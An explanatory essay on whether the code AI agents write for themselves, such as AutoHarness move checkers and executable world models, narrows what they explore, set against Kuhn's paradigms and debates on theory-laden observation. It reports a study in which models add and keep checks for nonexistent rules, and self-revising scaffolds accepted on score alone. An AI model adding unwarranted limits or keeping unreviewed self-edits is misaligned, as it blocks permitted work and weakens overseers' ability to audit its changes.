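# Self-built scaffolds as theory-laden frames: whether the code AI agents write for themselves limits what they explore

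## What a self-built scaffold is and what it is accused of

A self-built scaffold is software that an AI agent has written or changed for itself and keeps using in later work. It may be a function that rejects illegal moves in a game, a program that predicts how an environment will respond, a saved routine, or a new version of one of the agent's tools. Agents write such code to do better at their tasks, and often they do. The suspicion is that the same code also narrows what the agent later tries, notices and believes, roughly as an accepted theory narrows what scientists look for, according to the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn.

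### The model and the software around it

A large language model takes in text and puts out text. On its own, it retains nothing between calls and cannot open a file or press a key. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness, which is ordinary software that adds these missing abilities. The harness assembles a prompt, sends it to the model, carries out whatever action the model's answer names, and feeds the result back so that the model can act again. An agent is a language model run in this loop.

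Many papers call this surrounding software a harness and others call it a scaffold. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, note that some researchers reserve "scaffold" for what engineers assemble before a run, but that the two terms overlap in practice. "Scaffold" is more convenient for discussing the parts that can change, and it covers everything around the model: prompts, tools, checks, memory and the control loop. Gertler and colleagues give the example of a web-browsing research agent whose scaffold stores the source list between sessions, restricts the agent to certain domains, prompts the user before uploading a file, and checks that the cited pages support the final claims. The scaffold matters a lot to performance. In one comparison they cite, the same model scored 2% on 50 mobile-app programming tasks inside the open-source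 scaffold OpenCode and 12% inside Cursor, though the comparison did not equalise computing effort.

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent at time $t$ as a pair,

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the model's trained parameters and $\Sigma_t$ for the scaffold. They keep a third thing separate, the passing state of a run, such as the conversation so far or a half-finished plan. That state usually disappears when the task ends, whereas a change to $\Sigma$ stays until something undoes it. So a throwaway script that the agent runs once to count pixels does not belong to a self-built scaffold. The same script, saved to a folder and called in every later task, does.

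Sometimes an agent writes part of its scaffold because the researchers' prompt tells it to keep an up-to-date program that models the game. Other systems run a loop, which *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes formally. The current agent $A_k$ works on tasks and uses its failures to generate a candidate change $c$ to its own prompts, code or tools. The system then tests the changed agent on a validation set. If the evidence is good enough, the next agent is $A_{k+1} = A_k \oplus c$, the old agent with the change built in; otherwise $A_{k+1} = A_k$. The next agent works on later tasks and generates later changes.

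*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) distinguishes systems in which the agent's own model proposes edits to the scaffold from systems in which a separate coding model does. The distinction matters because evidence from scaffolds that researchers, vendors or a second model wrote is indirect. It shows that code can limit an agent, which nobody doubts, but not that agents limit themselves with code they write.

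The simplest kind of self-written code is the move checker. In *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a function, `is_legal_action()`, that checks the moves the same model later proposes. This is constraint code, meaning code that determines which proposed actions get through. A saved skill, by contrast, adds a shortcut without blocking anything. Ren and colleagues give the example of a learned collect-wood routine, which an agent can call instead of working out the steps again. Agents also edit their own tools. Shah and Kathrotia describe coding agents that rewrote their file-patching tool as an editor that anchors each change to a particular line.

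The richest kind is the executable world model, a program the agent writes to predict how its environment responds to actions. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The agent fills in Python files for the game's state, the rules by which it changes, and a planner. A verifier replays past actions through the program and checks that it reproduces the recorded screens. A second tool runs a plan in the program and the real game side by side, and stops at the first step where they differ. Even this scaffold is only partly self-built, since the agent wrote the theory of the game but Rodionov supplied the empty interfaces and both tools.

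### Hypothesis spaces and paradigms

An agent's hypothesis space is the set of explanations or solutions that it can represent and would consider. For example, an agent learning an unknown game with a key and a door might use a program that predicts whether the door opens based only on whether the agent is holding the key. Such a program allows only four rules: the door always opens, never opens, opens only with the key, or opens only without it. On turn 3 the agent arrives without the key and finds the door shut. On turn 12 it returns with the key and the door opens. These two observations rule out every rule except "the door opens only with the key". But the door actually opens from turn 10 onwards, whatever anyone is carrying. The agent could not have found this rule by elimination, because it was not one of the four candidates.

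The agent could discover the problem by returning on turn 15 without the key. If it found the door open, that would refute the last remaining rule, and having no rules left is a sign that the space of rules it started with was too small. But an agent that already believes the key opens the door has little reason to go back without it.

Real agents mostly write in general-purpose languages like Python, where a turn counter takes a line or two. The strict worry, that the agent *cannot* represent the right answer, will therefore seldom apply when the agent is free to rewrite its world model. The other half of the definition may still apply, because an agent that already has a working key-based program might not consider a rule about waiting.

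The comparison with science draws on Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which used "paradigm" for the shared theories, methods and model solutions that guide a scientific field. Kuhn likened a paradigm to an accepted judicial decision in the common law, which later work spells out under new conditions and rarely just copies. Normal science is the puzzle-solving that takes a paradigm for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* compares it to doing a crossword, where the solver expects an answer to exist and familiar methods to find it. An anomaly is a result that the accepted theory did not lead scientists to expect. On Kuhn's account, scientists ignore anomalies or explain them away where they can, and only a build-up of especially troublesome ones brings on a crisis of confidence and, sometimes, a new paradigm. To Kuhn, normal science seemed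 an attempt to force nature into a "preformed and relatively inflexible box", and phenomena that don't fit are "often not seen at all".

Kuhn also argued that these restrictions are essential to the development of science, because they make scientists study a small range of problems in a depth they would otherwise never attempt. He held that the restrictions loosen once the paradigm stops working. So a self-built scaffold could closely resemble a paradigm and still be worth having, provided that something loosens it in time. But a paradigm belongs to a community that trains its members in it and ignores those who cling to older views. A single agent's scaffold has no such community, so if the comparison holds, it has to hold for what happens within one investigator.

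*Puzzles to Paradigms* (2026), a survey of research that people and agents do together, already uses these terms to sort scientific work into puzzle-solving, the evaluation of anomalies and the search for new paradigms. The accusation against self-built scaffolds is a causal claim, so it needs more analysis than a classification does.

### Four claims and their opposite

As a single sentence ("the code narrows the agent") the accusation is too loose to test. It contains at least four claims, and any of them could be true while the others fail:

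1. The code limits which actions the agent tries.
2. The code limits what the agent notices.
3. The code stays in use after it has become wrong.
4. Early code steers the code that the agent writes later.

Against them stands the opposite claim, that self-written code enlarges what an agent can reach.

The best evidence would be a comparison with the same model, on the same tasks and with the same computing budget, but without the self-written code. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a habit comes from the code or from the model. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, cites an analysis of 160 records of ARC-AGI-3 play that found agents importing inappropriate ideas from familiar games, a kind of narrowness that could easily come from the model's training. Rodionov's own study comes close to the comparison needed. One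 version of the agent had to keep only a written description of each game. A second also had to keep an executable world model, a third was also prompted to simplify it, and a fourth also had to reproduce the recorded observations exactly. All four could run Python, so the study varied whether the agent had to keep its theory as a lasting program, not whether it had access to code. The differences between versions were smaller than Rodionov had expected, and often smaller than the gains from a stronger model or more reasoning effort.

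Even this design measures a score that rewards finishing levels in few actions, so an agent that explores less may well do better. A test for narrowing also has to count how many different kinds of action the agent tried and how many rival explanations it wrote down or tested.

When a scaffold includes constraint code, its limit on actions is fairly simple to measure. Researchers can log every move the model proposes, check the blocked ones against the true rules, and count the false rejections, meaning permitted or useful actions that the code blocked by mistake. A low count would not quite show that the code leaves exploration unrestricted, because a model with its own checker in context may stop proposing moves that the checker is likely to reject. Researchers therefore also need to compare the range of proposals with and without the checker.

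To test whether code limits what an agent notices, an experimenter could plant an anomaly in the agent's observations and see whether the agent mentions it, investigates it or revises anything. A good fit to past data cannot replace this test. *Tycho* (2026) reports a world-model program that its verifier accepted on all 394 graded transitions of one game, but the replay covered only the final successful attempts and could not test the program on branches the agent never took. Self-written code might just as well improve noticing. A program that predicts the whole next screen makes a small discrepancy stand out, whereas a model that has only a loose description to compare with the same screen might miss it.

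There is some indirect experimental support for the claim about persistence. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed models records of a simple board game in which every move was legal, and asked them to choose protective checks from a menu. When the records contained a harmless coincidence, a repeated square, models turned on a check for a nonexistent rule in 15 of 60 runs. One model accounted for 11 of the 15. Models never turned on the check when the records were featureless. In a separate loop that could add checks but never remove them, 11 of 60 runs had added the useless check by the fourth round. When models were allowed to reconsider, they removed it 88% of the time, so much of the persistence came from the loop's design. The researchers also wrote the menu themselves, and the check blocked no legal moves, so the experiment shows that unwarranted code can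 remain in place but not that it restricts anything. A direct test would change an environment's rules halfway through and measure how long the agent keeps its old code, and how long the same model without that code keeps relying on the old rule.

If an agent's early code steers its later code, the process is path dependent, meaning that the final outcome depends on early steps even when later conditions are the same. In the extreme case, called lock-in, the process no longer leaves an inferior option. Self-revision makes path dependence possible because each accepted change becomes part of the agent that writes the next one. Shah and Kathrotia say that refining a single scaffold step by step frequently stalls when early structural choices constrain later edits, but in many of the systems they survey, a separate model does the editing. To test for path dependence cleanly, researchers could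 start several copies of one model with different early code, give them identical tasks from then on, and check whether their scaffolds converge.

The evidence for the opposite claim begins with higher scores. Lou and colleagues report an average reward of 0.745 for a model with its self-written checker and 0.673 without it, across 16 one-player games. Shah and Kathrotia raised the share of solved tasks from 5% to 40% on 40 held-out software bugs by evolving the scaffold one module at a time, while three attempts per task with the original scaffold still solved only 5%. However, a separate model wrote those improvements, so the result is indirect, like much of the evidence on the other side. Higher scores are also compatible with all four claims of narrowing, because a checker that prevents illegal moves may occasionally block a good one and still raise the score overall.

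How much this matters depends on what people use agents for. In a game, an agent that misses a rule loses a level. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) write that lasting revisions to a scaffold affect scientific reliability, among other things, because an accepted revision carries over from one run to the next. If an agent analysing scientific data writes a filter that discards odd readings as noise, later analyses may inherit the filter, and people reading the results may never learn of the discarded readings. There are hints of narrowing in AI-assisted science at large. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) cites a study by Hao and colleagues of 41.3 million papers, in which scientists who used AI tools published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63%. That finding concerns AI tools of every kind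 and does not isolate the effect of code that agents write for themselves. *The Denario project* (2025), which describes a system of research agents, expects nearly the opposite, that language models may unsettle normal science.

The risk is even greater when agents revise themselves, because a scaffold that narrows an agent's view of its tasks may also narrow its view of what needs fixing. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends treating each change to a scaffold like a change to safety-critical software and providing causal evidence of why it helped. Most self-revising systems accept an edit when a score goes up, but a higher score would not show whether the agent had stopped trying some approaches.

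## How an agent writes its own move checker, and which errors it cannot see

The claim that self-written code limits which actions an agent tries is easiest to examine when the code only allows or blocks moves. In AutoHarness, a Google DeepMind system, a model writes this kind of move checker for itself. Lou and colleagues built it because models often lose games by making illegal moves rather than by being outplayed. In a chess competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, illegal moves caused 78% of the losses of Gemini-2.5-Flash, one of Google's smaller models.

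### How the system writes and tests the code

The model writes the bodies of two Python functions. `propose_action(board)` takes the current position as text and returns a move. `is_legal_action(board, action)` takes a position and a move and returns True or False. The researchers fix the functions' names and inputs and the loop around them. The prompt describes the game and the kinds of action it allows, but Lou and colleagues removed lists of legal moves, such as the 20 legal opening moves in the original chess text, because a program could have copied them.

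A first attempt often fails, so the system keeps all its attempts in a tree, where each program is a child of the one it revises. It chooses which program to revise next by Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible rewards for each option, draws one value at random from each range, and picks the option with the highest draw. This usually favors options that look good, but one that looks worse and has had few trials is still picked sometimes because its range is wide. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives a three-option example in which the method picks one option about 82% of the time, another about 18%, and the last practically never.

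The version in AutoHarness follows Tang, Hu and colleagues, in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, who treat each program as an option. Its payoff $\theta$ is the chance that one more revision produces a fully correct program. If a program scores $h$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $N$ revisions of it have already failed, the draw comes from

$$\theta \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(1 + C h,\; 1 + C(1-h) + N\big),$$

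a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1 with mean $(1 + Ch)/(2 + C + N)$. The constant $C$ sets how much the score counts, and it appears to be what Lou and colleagues call the heuristic weight, which they set to 1. With $C = 1$, a program that scores 0.9 but has failed to yield a correct revision six times has a mean of 1.9/9, or about 0.21. A fresh program that scores only 0.5 has a mean of 1.5/3 = 0.5, so the search will probably turn to the fresh one. With $C = 10$ the order flips: the much-revised program has a mean of about 0.56 and the fresh one 0.5. AutoHarness therefore searches quite broadly among programs, though it judges all of them by the same score.

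That score is the share of moves that are legal. To measure it, the system runs the code in 10 copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps, stopping a run as soon as the code makes an illegal move or crashes. It then samples at most five failed steps and passes them to the critic, which consolidates the errors. The refiner, another call to the language model, receives these errors with the old code and writes a new version. The process repeats until the score reaches 1.0 or time runs out.

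The finished code can act as a filter, a verifier or a policy. As a filter, it generates a set of moves with `propose_action`, and the language model ranks them. As a verifier, it uses `is_legal_action` to check a move proposed by the language model. If it rejects the move, the model tries again with a warning in its prompt that the move was illegal. As a policy, the code picks the move without calling the language model.

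If the code wrongly rejected a legal move, the evidence would depend on how the code is used. A filter would leave the move out of the options given to the model. With a verifier, the model can still propose the move, and the false warning it receives leaves a record that someone can check. A policy leaves no such record, because only the code proposes moves. Lou and colleagues mostly study the verifier.

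### Results

The games come from *TextArena* (2025), a collection of text-based games for testing language models. Lou and colleagues used 145 one- and two-player games, including 13 versions of Pig Dice and nine of the number puzzle 2048. For the 32 games they studied most closely, the search took 14.5 iterations on average, and 19 of those games needed fewer than ten. Chess took 64 and Othello 62. In new test runs, the code made only legal moves in all 145 games.

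Gemini-2.5-Flash with its checker played the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro in 16 two-player games, with 40 matches per game. It came out ahead in nine of the games and won 56.3% of matches to Pro's 38.2%. It won 64.8% of matches against Flash without the checker. In the 16 one-player games, its average reward was 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Pro. Two games, PegJump and RushHour, account for about two thirds of its gain over Flash without the checker. As one would expect, these are the games in which Flash made the largest share of illegal moves without the checker (32% and 18%).

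The code-only policy did better still, averaging 0.870 on the one-player games against 0.844 for GPT-5.2-High, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. Running the policy cost almost nothing, while the GPT-5.2 experiments cost about $640. The policy's lead is not very solid, though, because GPT-5.2-High played each game only five times and scored higher in five games, while the policy scored higher in three and they tied in eight. The policy's average is higher because it won those three by wide margins, above all PegJump (1.000 against 0.429).

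Lou and colleagues write in their abstract that the code prevents all illegal moves. That holds for the test runs, where the code chose the moves. When the language model chose them and the code only checked, legality fell below 100% in seven of the 16 one-player games, with a low of 96.59% in a sliding-tile puzzle. Lou and colleagues don't explain the drop, but a likely reason is that the model proposed kinds of move that `propose_action` had never generated, so the checker had never been run on them. These errors are on record because the game rejected the moves.

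### The error that no rule corrects

A checker can be wrong in two ways, and the instructions for revising the code cover only one of them.

| Checker | Game | Stated response |
|---|---|---|
| accepts the move | legal | none needed |
| accepts the move | illegal | revise both functions |
| rejects the move | illegal | revise `propose_action` only |
| rejects the move | legal | none stated |

The last row is a false rejection. The published description suggests that AutoHarness does not correct such errors, though the software may contain a rule that the paper omits. Only illegal moves and crashes count as failures, so a legal move that the checker wrongly rejects would never reach the critic. The only stated reason to revise `is_legal_action` is that it was too lenient. A revision might loosen it by accident, but no step in the description is meant to do so.

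The rule in the third row implies that some rejected moves reach the game during training, since otherwise the system could not determine that they were illegal. The system could therefore detect when the game accepts a move that the checker has rejected. But this check would cover only the moves that `propose_action` produces, and the same model wrote both functions, so a rule missing from one may well be missing from the other.

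The reported results don't fill this gap. Lou and colleagues measure legality in the test runs and in actual play, and both times they count how many of the moves made were legal. Reward gives only a weak hint. With its checker, the model scored a perfect 1.000 in seven of the one-player games, so those checkers left at least one way to win open, but we can't tell from the reward how many other ways they closed.

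Suppose a chess position has 30 legal moves, and the checker accepts 28 of them and no illegal ones. The two that it wrongly rejects are castling, a joint move of king and rook, and an *en passant* capture, a special pawn move. Two standard measures describe such a checker:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{legal moves accepted}}{\text{all moves accepted}} = \frac{28}{28}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{legal moves accepted}}{\text{all legal moves}} = \frac{28}{30}.$$

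AutoHarness scores precision, the share of accepted moves that are legal. Recall is the share of legal moves that the checker accepts, so false rejections lower it. If the agent plays a thousand games with this checker and makes 40,000 moves, the score is 40,000 out of 40,000, because only accepted moves reach the board and every move this checker accepts is legal. Recall is still 28/30, and the score would not show this even after another thousand games.

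A checker might instead accept all 30 legal moves and two illegal ones, which gives it perfect recall and a precision of 30/32, or about 94%. The first time the agent plays one of the two illegal moves, the game returns an error and the system revises the code. This checker is also wrong about two moves, but ordinary play corrects it.

The score may even encourage false rejections. Castling is legal only if neither the king nor the rook has moved before, and a diagram of the current position doesn't show that. If the checker receives only the diagram, it can't reliably determine whether castling is legal. If it allows castling, it will sometimes let an illegal attempt through, which ends the run and lowers the score. Always forbidding castling carries no penalty, so a search for a score of 1.0 would tend to end with a checker that does so. Whether any AutoHarness checker does this is unknown,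 but it would be worth examining the chess code for it.

Finding such errors requires letting some rejected moves through on purpose. Suppose the model proposes a legal castling move on one turn in 50, the checker rejects it, and the loop sends one rejected move in 20 to the game anyway. Castling is then tested about once in 1,000 turns, and after 3,000 turns the chance of at least one test is about 95%. Some illegal moves also get through, which is a minor problem in training but a serious one in a tournament.

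The blind spot comes partly from the setting that Lou and colleagues chose. Several of them had worked on an earlier system with a fuller signal, described in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025). In that system, the model writes a program for the whole game, using records of random play that include the legal actions at every step. The system turns these records into tests, some of which check whether moves are legal, so a program that forbids castling would fail once the records contained a castling move. Lou and colleagues deliberately gave up that signal, arguing that in many real situations an agent has to work out what is allowed from feedback.

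Scoring programs by their results can also discourage false rejections. For the code-only policy, AutoHarness gives a program 0 if it makes an illegal move and $0.5 + 0.5r$ otherwise, where $r$ is the reward at the end of the game. A program that never plays a winning move then scores lower than one that does, but this helps only if the search writes the better program. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to web-browsing and search agents. Its system measures success on 50 held-out tasks and undoes code changes that lower it. In a single comparison run, final success was 36% with this safeguard and 22% without. A separate model wrote the changes, so this is indirect evidence about self-built scaffolds. The safeguard would catch a false rejection only if it made the agent fail some of those 50 tasks.

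Rare errors can still decide games. If a move checker has a recall of 28/30, one of the two missing moves might be the only good one. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, withheld a tiebreak rule from a model that was writing a program of a board game. The rule decided 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. The program could pass every test sampled from random play, yet an agent that planned with the incomplete rules scored 0.404 against an opponent that planned with the true ones, compared with an expected 0.495 for evenly matched players. The default `propose_action` in AutoHarness is meant to propose a random valid move, so its tests may also include few of the positions that good players reach.

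### How often model-written checkers reject too much

No one seems to have counted how often checkers that screen an agent's own moves reject valid ones. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *VerifierBench* for a related kind of code, programs that judge whether finished work is correct. They asked 19 models to write such programs for 222 tasks and ran them on nearly 5,000 hidden solutions, some valid and some not. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones.

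One task was to submit a credit-card application and record why a customer wanted to close an account. The model wrote a list of permitted tools but left out a harmless query that looks up the customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions used that query, so the model's program rejected them all. The model had tested the program, but with a solution that also left out the query. In another task, the code had to judge software repairs, and the model tested it only with repairs in places the code already allowed. Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing and point out that more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake. The same problem appears in the castling example, where play took the place of tests.

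These numbers greatly overstate how many false rejections would go unnoticed in a move checker. Between 88% and 96% of them came from programs that rejected every solution, and a move checker that rejected every move would stop the game, so someone would quickly notice. Only the remaining 4% to 12% came from programs that accepted some solutions and wrongly rejected others, an error that could survive in AutoHarness.

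Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, found the same tendency to reject in programs that models wrote to judge agents' work. Writing down everything that should count as acceptable is hard for people too. They cite a review of 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, in which 93 software developers flagged 61.1% of them for tests that could reject valid solutions.

False rejections are easy to count when there is an independent judge of the right answer. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports on a verifier that screened the completed work of customer-service agents. In the retail tasks, it rejected 83 of 137 faulty episodes and 16 of 92 correct ones, a false rejection rate of 17%. In the airline tasks, it rejected seven of 17 correct episodes. The verifier came with the harness, so these results are not evidence about agents that write their own.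 Many people would accept some false rejections in exchange for letting less faulty work through. In retail, faulty work passed as finished in 21% of episodes with the verifier and 58% with a minimal harness.

### A fixed number of mines and a lost gamble

Self-written code can also steer an agent without blocking anything. Lou and colleagues print part of the policy that Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote for Minesweeper, in which the player uncovers cells on a grid and uses the revealed numbers to avoid hidden mines. The code first looks for cells that must be safe given the numbers. If it finds none, it picks the hidden cell with the lowest estimated risk. For a cell with no number next to it, the estimate is the number of unlocated mines divided by the number of undetermined cells. The code reads the size of the board from the text, but it sets the number of mines to 10, with the comment "This is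 a common setup."

Suppose someone ran this policy on a board with 20 mines. Once the code has located 12 of them and 20 cells remain undetermined, it subtracts 12 from its assumed total of 10, replaces the negative result with zero, and gives every isolated cell a risk of zero. The real risk is 8 in 20, or 40%. Because the policy always picks the cell with the lowest estimated risk, it would choose those cells.

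The policy scored 0.940 in the game it was written for, against the bare model's 0.637, so the assumption seems to have done little harm there. AutoHarness also wrote separate code for each of the other three versions of Minesweeper. The assumption would become a problem if the code were reused elsewhere, and Lou and colleagues do hope to build a library of reusable harnesses. But anyone who reads the code can find the assumption, which has a comment beside it, and easily change it. The same belief would be much harder to find in a model's parameters.

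The result that looks most like narrowing comes from a game called Bandit. In a bandit problem, a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and has to try each often enough to learn which is best. This makes it close to a pure test of exploration. The bare model's average reward was 0.398, and the average with its checker was 0.208. Bandit was the only one of the 16 one-player games in which the model had a lower reward with the checker than without it.

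That evidence is limited because it rests on 20 matches per agent, and the paper doesn't report how much the rewards varied. Rewards range from 0 to 1. If every match had ended at 0 or 1, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.14, and the gap of 0.19 would be only 1.3 standard errors, which could easily happen by chance. The true spread must be somewhat smaller, because an average of 0.398 over 20 matches requires some rewards between 0 and 1. Even so, one bad result among 16 games is not surprising. Gemini-2.5-Pro had no checker and scored 0.201.

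The share of legal moves was almost identical for the bare model (99.76%) and the model with the checker (99.77%), but these figures cover only the moves that reached the game. They don't show how much the checker affected play, because a checker that blocked a third of the legal moves would produce the same figure. A log of the rejected moves or a few hundred more matches would settle the question.

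### What the checker makes possible

When a game's rules are fixed and written down, there is a good case that the checker widens the agent's search. Nearly a third of the bare model's moves in PegJump were illegal, and a player learns nothing from an illegal move about which legal moves are good. With the checker in place, the model could use its attempts on legal moves, and its reward rose from 0.325 to 0.782. Written rules also make false rejections easy to find. Ordinary chess software can list every legal move in a position, so anyone with the full checker could measure its recall on thousands of positions. If the checker forbade castling, the test could reveal this as an ordinary bug to fix.

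The case is weaker for games with vague rules. Lou and colleagues left out nine games in which players act through free conversation, such as the party game Mafia, because legal moves are not clearly defined in them. In an unfamiliar game without instructions, an agent can learn what is allowed only by trying things, and there is no rulebook to compare its checker with.

The case for a move checker also gets weaker as models improve. Without a checker, GPT-5.2-High made only legal moves in 14 of the 16 one-player games, so any move a checker rejected in those games would have been legal. In PegJump, though, the model still made illegal moves 22% of the time.

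## What theory-ladenness means, and which versions can apply to code

If an agent writes a chess move checker that wrongly forbids castling, the resulting games will contain no castling, and so no evidence that the checker is wrong. Philosophers of science have long worried about a similar problem, which they call the theory-ladenness of observation: a theory shapes the evidence that scientists then use to test it. The term covers at least four different claims, some of which fit an agent's code much better than others.

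### Four claims with one name

All four go against the view of scientific method associated with Francis Bacon. As Feser explains in *Hanson on observation* (2025), this view holds that scientists should begin by collecting observations without theoretical preconceptions, because only neutral observations could give them an objective basis for choosing between theories.

The oldest claim is that instrument readings depend on theory. In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem asked readers to imagine an experimenter watching a small iron bar swing and throw a spot of light along a ruler. Asked what he is doing, the experimenter will say he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil, not studying the bar's swings. Getting from the spot of light to the resistance takes a good deal of electrical theory, and a mistake in that theory could make the measurement wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia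 of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) makes the same point about a thermometer. A reading is evidence of a patient's temperature only if certain claims about thermometers are true, whether or not the person reading it has thought about them.

The claim about perception is more radical. Norwood Russell Hanson wrote in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) that "seeing is a 'theory-laden' undertaking". Evolving Thoughts' *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (2011) quotes this sentence and finds it rather vague, but Hanson's examples make it clearer. He held that a physicist looking at an X-ray tube sees it in terms of circuit theory, thermionic emission and much else, and that a layman cannot see what the physicist sees. He also thought it "too easy" to say that Tycho Brahe and Kepler made the same observations of the sky and merely used them differently.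 Kuhn took up the idea four years later in *Structure*, arguing that what people see depends partly on what earlier experience has taught them to see.

Kuhn also claimed that a word takes its meaning from the surrounding theory. If so, two investigators who both report a temperature are not reporting quite the same thing when one thinks of heat as a fluid and the other as the motion of molecules. Such differences in meaning are one source of what Kuhn called incommensurability, the lack of a common measure for comparing rival paradigms. The others are changes in what scientists see and in the standards they use to judge solutions.

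Finally, theories affect what people pay attention to, and therefore which experiments they choose. Kuhn compared Galileo with a follower of Aristotle, both watching a stone swing on a string. The Aristotelian would think of the stone as struggling to fall, so he would measure its weight, the height it had been raised to and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo thought of the stone as moving along part of a circle, so he cared about the radius, the angle and the time per swing. Even if both men had perfect eyesight and agreed on the meaning of every word, they would collect different data.

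### The playing cards

Kuhn's best-known evidence about perception came from a psychology experiment. In *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949), Bruner and Postman showed 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe five playing cards each, one at a time. Between one and four were trick cards with the wrong color for their suit, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to one second, until the student had named it correctly twice in a row.

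On average, the students recognized normal cards at 28 milliseconds and trick cards at 114. They had identified every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but still could not identify about one trick card in ten after exposures of a full second. All but one mistook a trick card for a normal one at least once, for instance by calling a red six of spades the six of hearts. Half gave compromise answers to red trick cards, describing the color as purple, rusty black or "black in red light". Sixteen became confused, and one of them, after seeing a red spade for 300 milliseconds, was no longer sure what a spade looks like.

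Wrong answers could be persistent. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times. Bruner and Postman thought the greatest barrier to recognition might be that a hypothesis tends to become fixed after minimal confirmation, and a black heart partly confirms the hypothesis "spade".

Students needed 360 milliseconds to recognize a trick card when it was the first card they saw, 230 after one earlier trick card, and 84 after two or three. (These figures can't be plain averages of the same readings that gave 114 overall, so Bruner and Postman presumably calculated them differently.) Earlier experience with normal cards did not help in this way, which suggests that the students had learned to expect trick cards and had not just got used to the apparatus. Bruner and Postman concede that their design cannot fully separate the two explanations.

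Kuhn treated the experiment as a model of scientific discovery, in which expectations make it difficult for anything new to emerge. He also drew a bolder conclusion, that scientists with different paradigms have different visual experiences of the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two eighteenth-century chemists. Joseph Priestley thought that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, while Antoine Lavoisier thought that they combine with oxygen. On Kuhn's view, if they watched the same experiment, each would have seen what fit his own theory.

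The card experiment doesn't support this very well. Most students recognized most of the trick cards once they had looked long enough, and scientists can usually look longer than a second. The finding may also be less secure than its fame suggests. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a register of replications, lists only one replication, by Horner and Tung in 2011. The outcome was mixed, and Horner and Tung considered it inconsistent with "resistance to incongruities".

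### Whether belief reaches perception

In *Observation Reconsidered*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1984) argued that people had read too much into such experiments. He accepted that perception is a kind of inference, since the pattern of light on the retina is compatible with many arrangements of objects and the visual system has to pick one. But for observation to depend on scientific theory, the visual system would also need access to whatever the perceiver believes. Fodor's counterexample was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. People who know that the lines are equal still see one as longer.

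Fodor concluded that perception is modular, meaning that each perceptual system draws inferences from a fixed, limited stock of information that the rest of the mind cannot change. His example was the parser, the system that picks out the words and grammar of speech. A modular parser uses only the sounds and a grammar of the language. If it could use all of the listener's beliefs, the listener would tend to hear what they expected, and would struggle with a sentence from a story about Pooh and Piglet in the middle of a philosophy lecture. People do use everything they know when forming beliefs, so those who know the illusion believe that the lines are equal even though they still see them as unequal. Fodor needed only perception, not belief, to be theory-neutral. If it is, scientists can see that a prediction has failed even when they are very fond of the theory behind it.

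Churchland's reply, *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality* (1988), argues that this would not be neutrality even if Fodor had the psychology right. Churchland counts an observation as neutral only if its truth doesn't depend on any general assumption about the world. If everybody is wired with the same assumptions, they will agree, but the assumptions may still be false, and nobody can correct them. He also thought Fodor had the psychology wrong. People who wear lenses that turn the world upside down are badly disoriented at first, and knowing how the lenses work doesn't help. After about a week of moving around in them, the illusion fades. Long practice can therefore change perception a good deal even when a belief doesn't change it at once. By the usual explanation, the Müller-Lyer illusion itself comes from years of practice judging the size of things at different distances.

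Some psychologists have reported similar effects, such as a heavy backpack making a hill look steeper or sadness making things look darker. In 2016 Firestone and Scholl rejected all such results in *Cognition does not affect perception*. One fault they found was a failure to separate what people see from what they judge, or from what they think the experimenter wants to hear. The same question applies to the cards. A student who glimpses a heart shape for 30 milliseconds and says "red" may have seen red, or may have seen no definite color and filled in the likely one. The reports of purple hearts are harder to explain as guesses, since no deck contains them.

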